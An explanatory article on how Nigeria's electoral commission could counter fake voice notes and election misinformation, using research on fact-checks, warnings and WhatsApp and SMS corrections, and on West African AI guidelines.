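Attahiru Jega, who chaired INEC from 2010 to 2015, recommended in early November that the commission build a chatbot if it had not already done so. If a former chairman was unsure whether INEC had a chatbot, few voters are likely to know about it. The chatbot also reaches only people who have mobile data and doubt a message enough to ask about it. The planned voice search, meant for people with impaired vision, would also help voters who cannot read.

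### Whether corrections work

There is good evidence that people in Nigeria and elsewhere accept fact-checks when they read them. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Britain. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims alone had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

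These results are encouraging, but the researchers showed people the fact-checks directly, which no fact-checker can do for a whole country. The claims were also not urgent. If a false claim keeps a voter from the polls, a correction read the day after the election comes too late, even if the voter fully accepts it.

Warning people in advance avoids that problem, but its effects depend on what the warning is about. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. In a test of about 22,000 users, those who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the technique. The gain is small, but advertising can bring it to millions of people cheaply.

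Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that general warnings about deepfakes made Americans more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and did not help them spot fakes. Amupitan was therefore right to say in November that telling citizens deepfakes exist is not an adequate defence.

A specific warning should work better. INEC could tell voters now that someone may send them a voice note saying the election has moved, and that it will announce any real change on its website, on national radio and by text message within the same half hour. Voters could then check the claim by turning on the radio, without having to judge whether the voice sounded synthetic. INEC should not promise that it will never postpone an election again, because it postponed the 2019 election only hours before voting.

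### Reaching people on WhatsApp and offline

Corrections can travel through WhatsApp too. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with a trusted civic group in Zimbabwe that sent messages about Covid-19 to 27,000 subscribers. The researchers randomised when people received the messages and compared those who had read them with those still waiting. Among 864 survey respondents, the messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations. They also seemed to reduce breaches of the lockdown by 30 percentage points, though the indirect method used to estimate this is imprecise. The subscribers had chosen to hear from the civic group, so people in a hostile party's WhatsApp group might respond less well.

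The best format for a correction on WhatsApp is probably another voice note, short enough to forward and recorded in the same language as the fake. It should begin with the fact ("Voting starts at 8:30 tomorrow morning"), so that someone who hears only the first five seconds remembers the correct information, and it should not replay the false recording.

Many voters will hear a rumour from a neighbour and never receive the recording. Radio stations, mosques, churches and market associations can reach them, and so can text messages, which don't need data or a smartphone. If the phone networks could together send 5,000 texts a second, 100 million would take about five and a half hours. INEC would have to start by midnight to finish before people left home, so it should agree the wording and the procedure with the networks in advance.

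INEC should send its first messages to its own temporary workers. It plans to have about four of them for every polling unit on 16 January. If they believed the recording and stayed away, voters who ignored it could still find nobody there to accredit them. Workers who knew the truth could also tell the people around them.

The number of people a correction reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a million registered voters hear the recording, 270,000 of them had planned to vote, and 30% of those believe it. That puts 81,000 votes at risk. If a correction convinces 80% of the believers it reaches, reaching a third of them in time would save about 22,000 votes, and reaching nine in ten would save about 58,000. If it still reached only a third but convinced all of them, it would save 27,000.

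### The West African guidelines

At the forum, ECOWAS and its network of electoral commissions promised to finish common guidelines on the responsible use of AI in elections, allAfrica reported. WAPNIG's *Communique* (2026), which West African members of parliament adopted in Freetown in May, noted that the region had no harmonised digital rules. It called on ECOWAS to develop a broader framework covering AI, data protection and platforms, but did not deal specifically with elections.

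Common guidelines could help where a single electoral commission has little influence. A dozen commissions asking Meta for the same emergency contact, or asking voice-cloning companies to protect the same list of officials, would be harder to ignore than one. The commissions could also agree on how to check rumours that start in a neighbouring country, since a fake recording in Hausa can spread from Niger into northern Nigeria in minutes.

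The guidelines are unlikely to change much in January. Guidelines normally leave each commission free to decide what to adopt, and INEC would have only weeks to turn these into instructions for its staff. Nigeria took years to amend section 24 even after a legally binding order from the ECOWAS Court. The guidelines may be more useful to Nigeria's neighbours, which could learn from whatever goes wrong in the 2027 elections.
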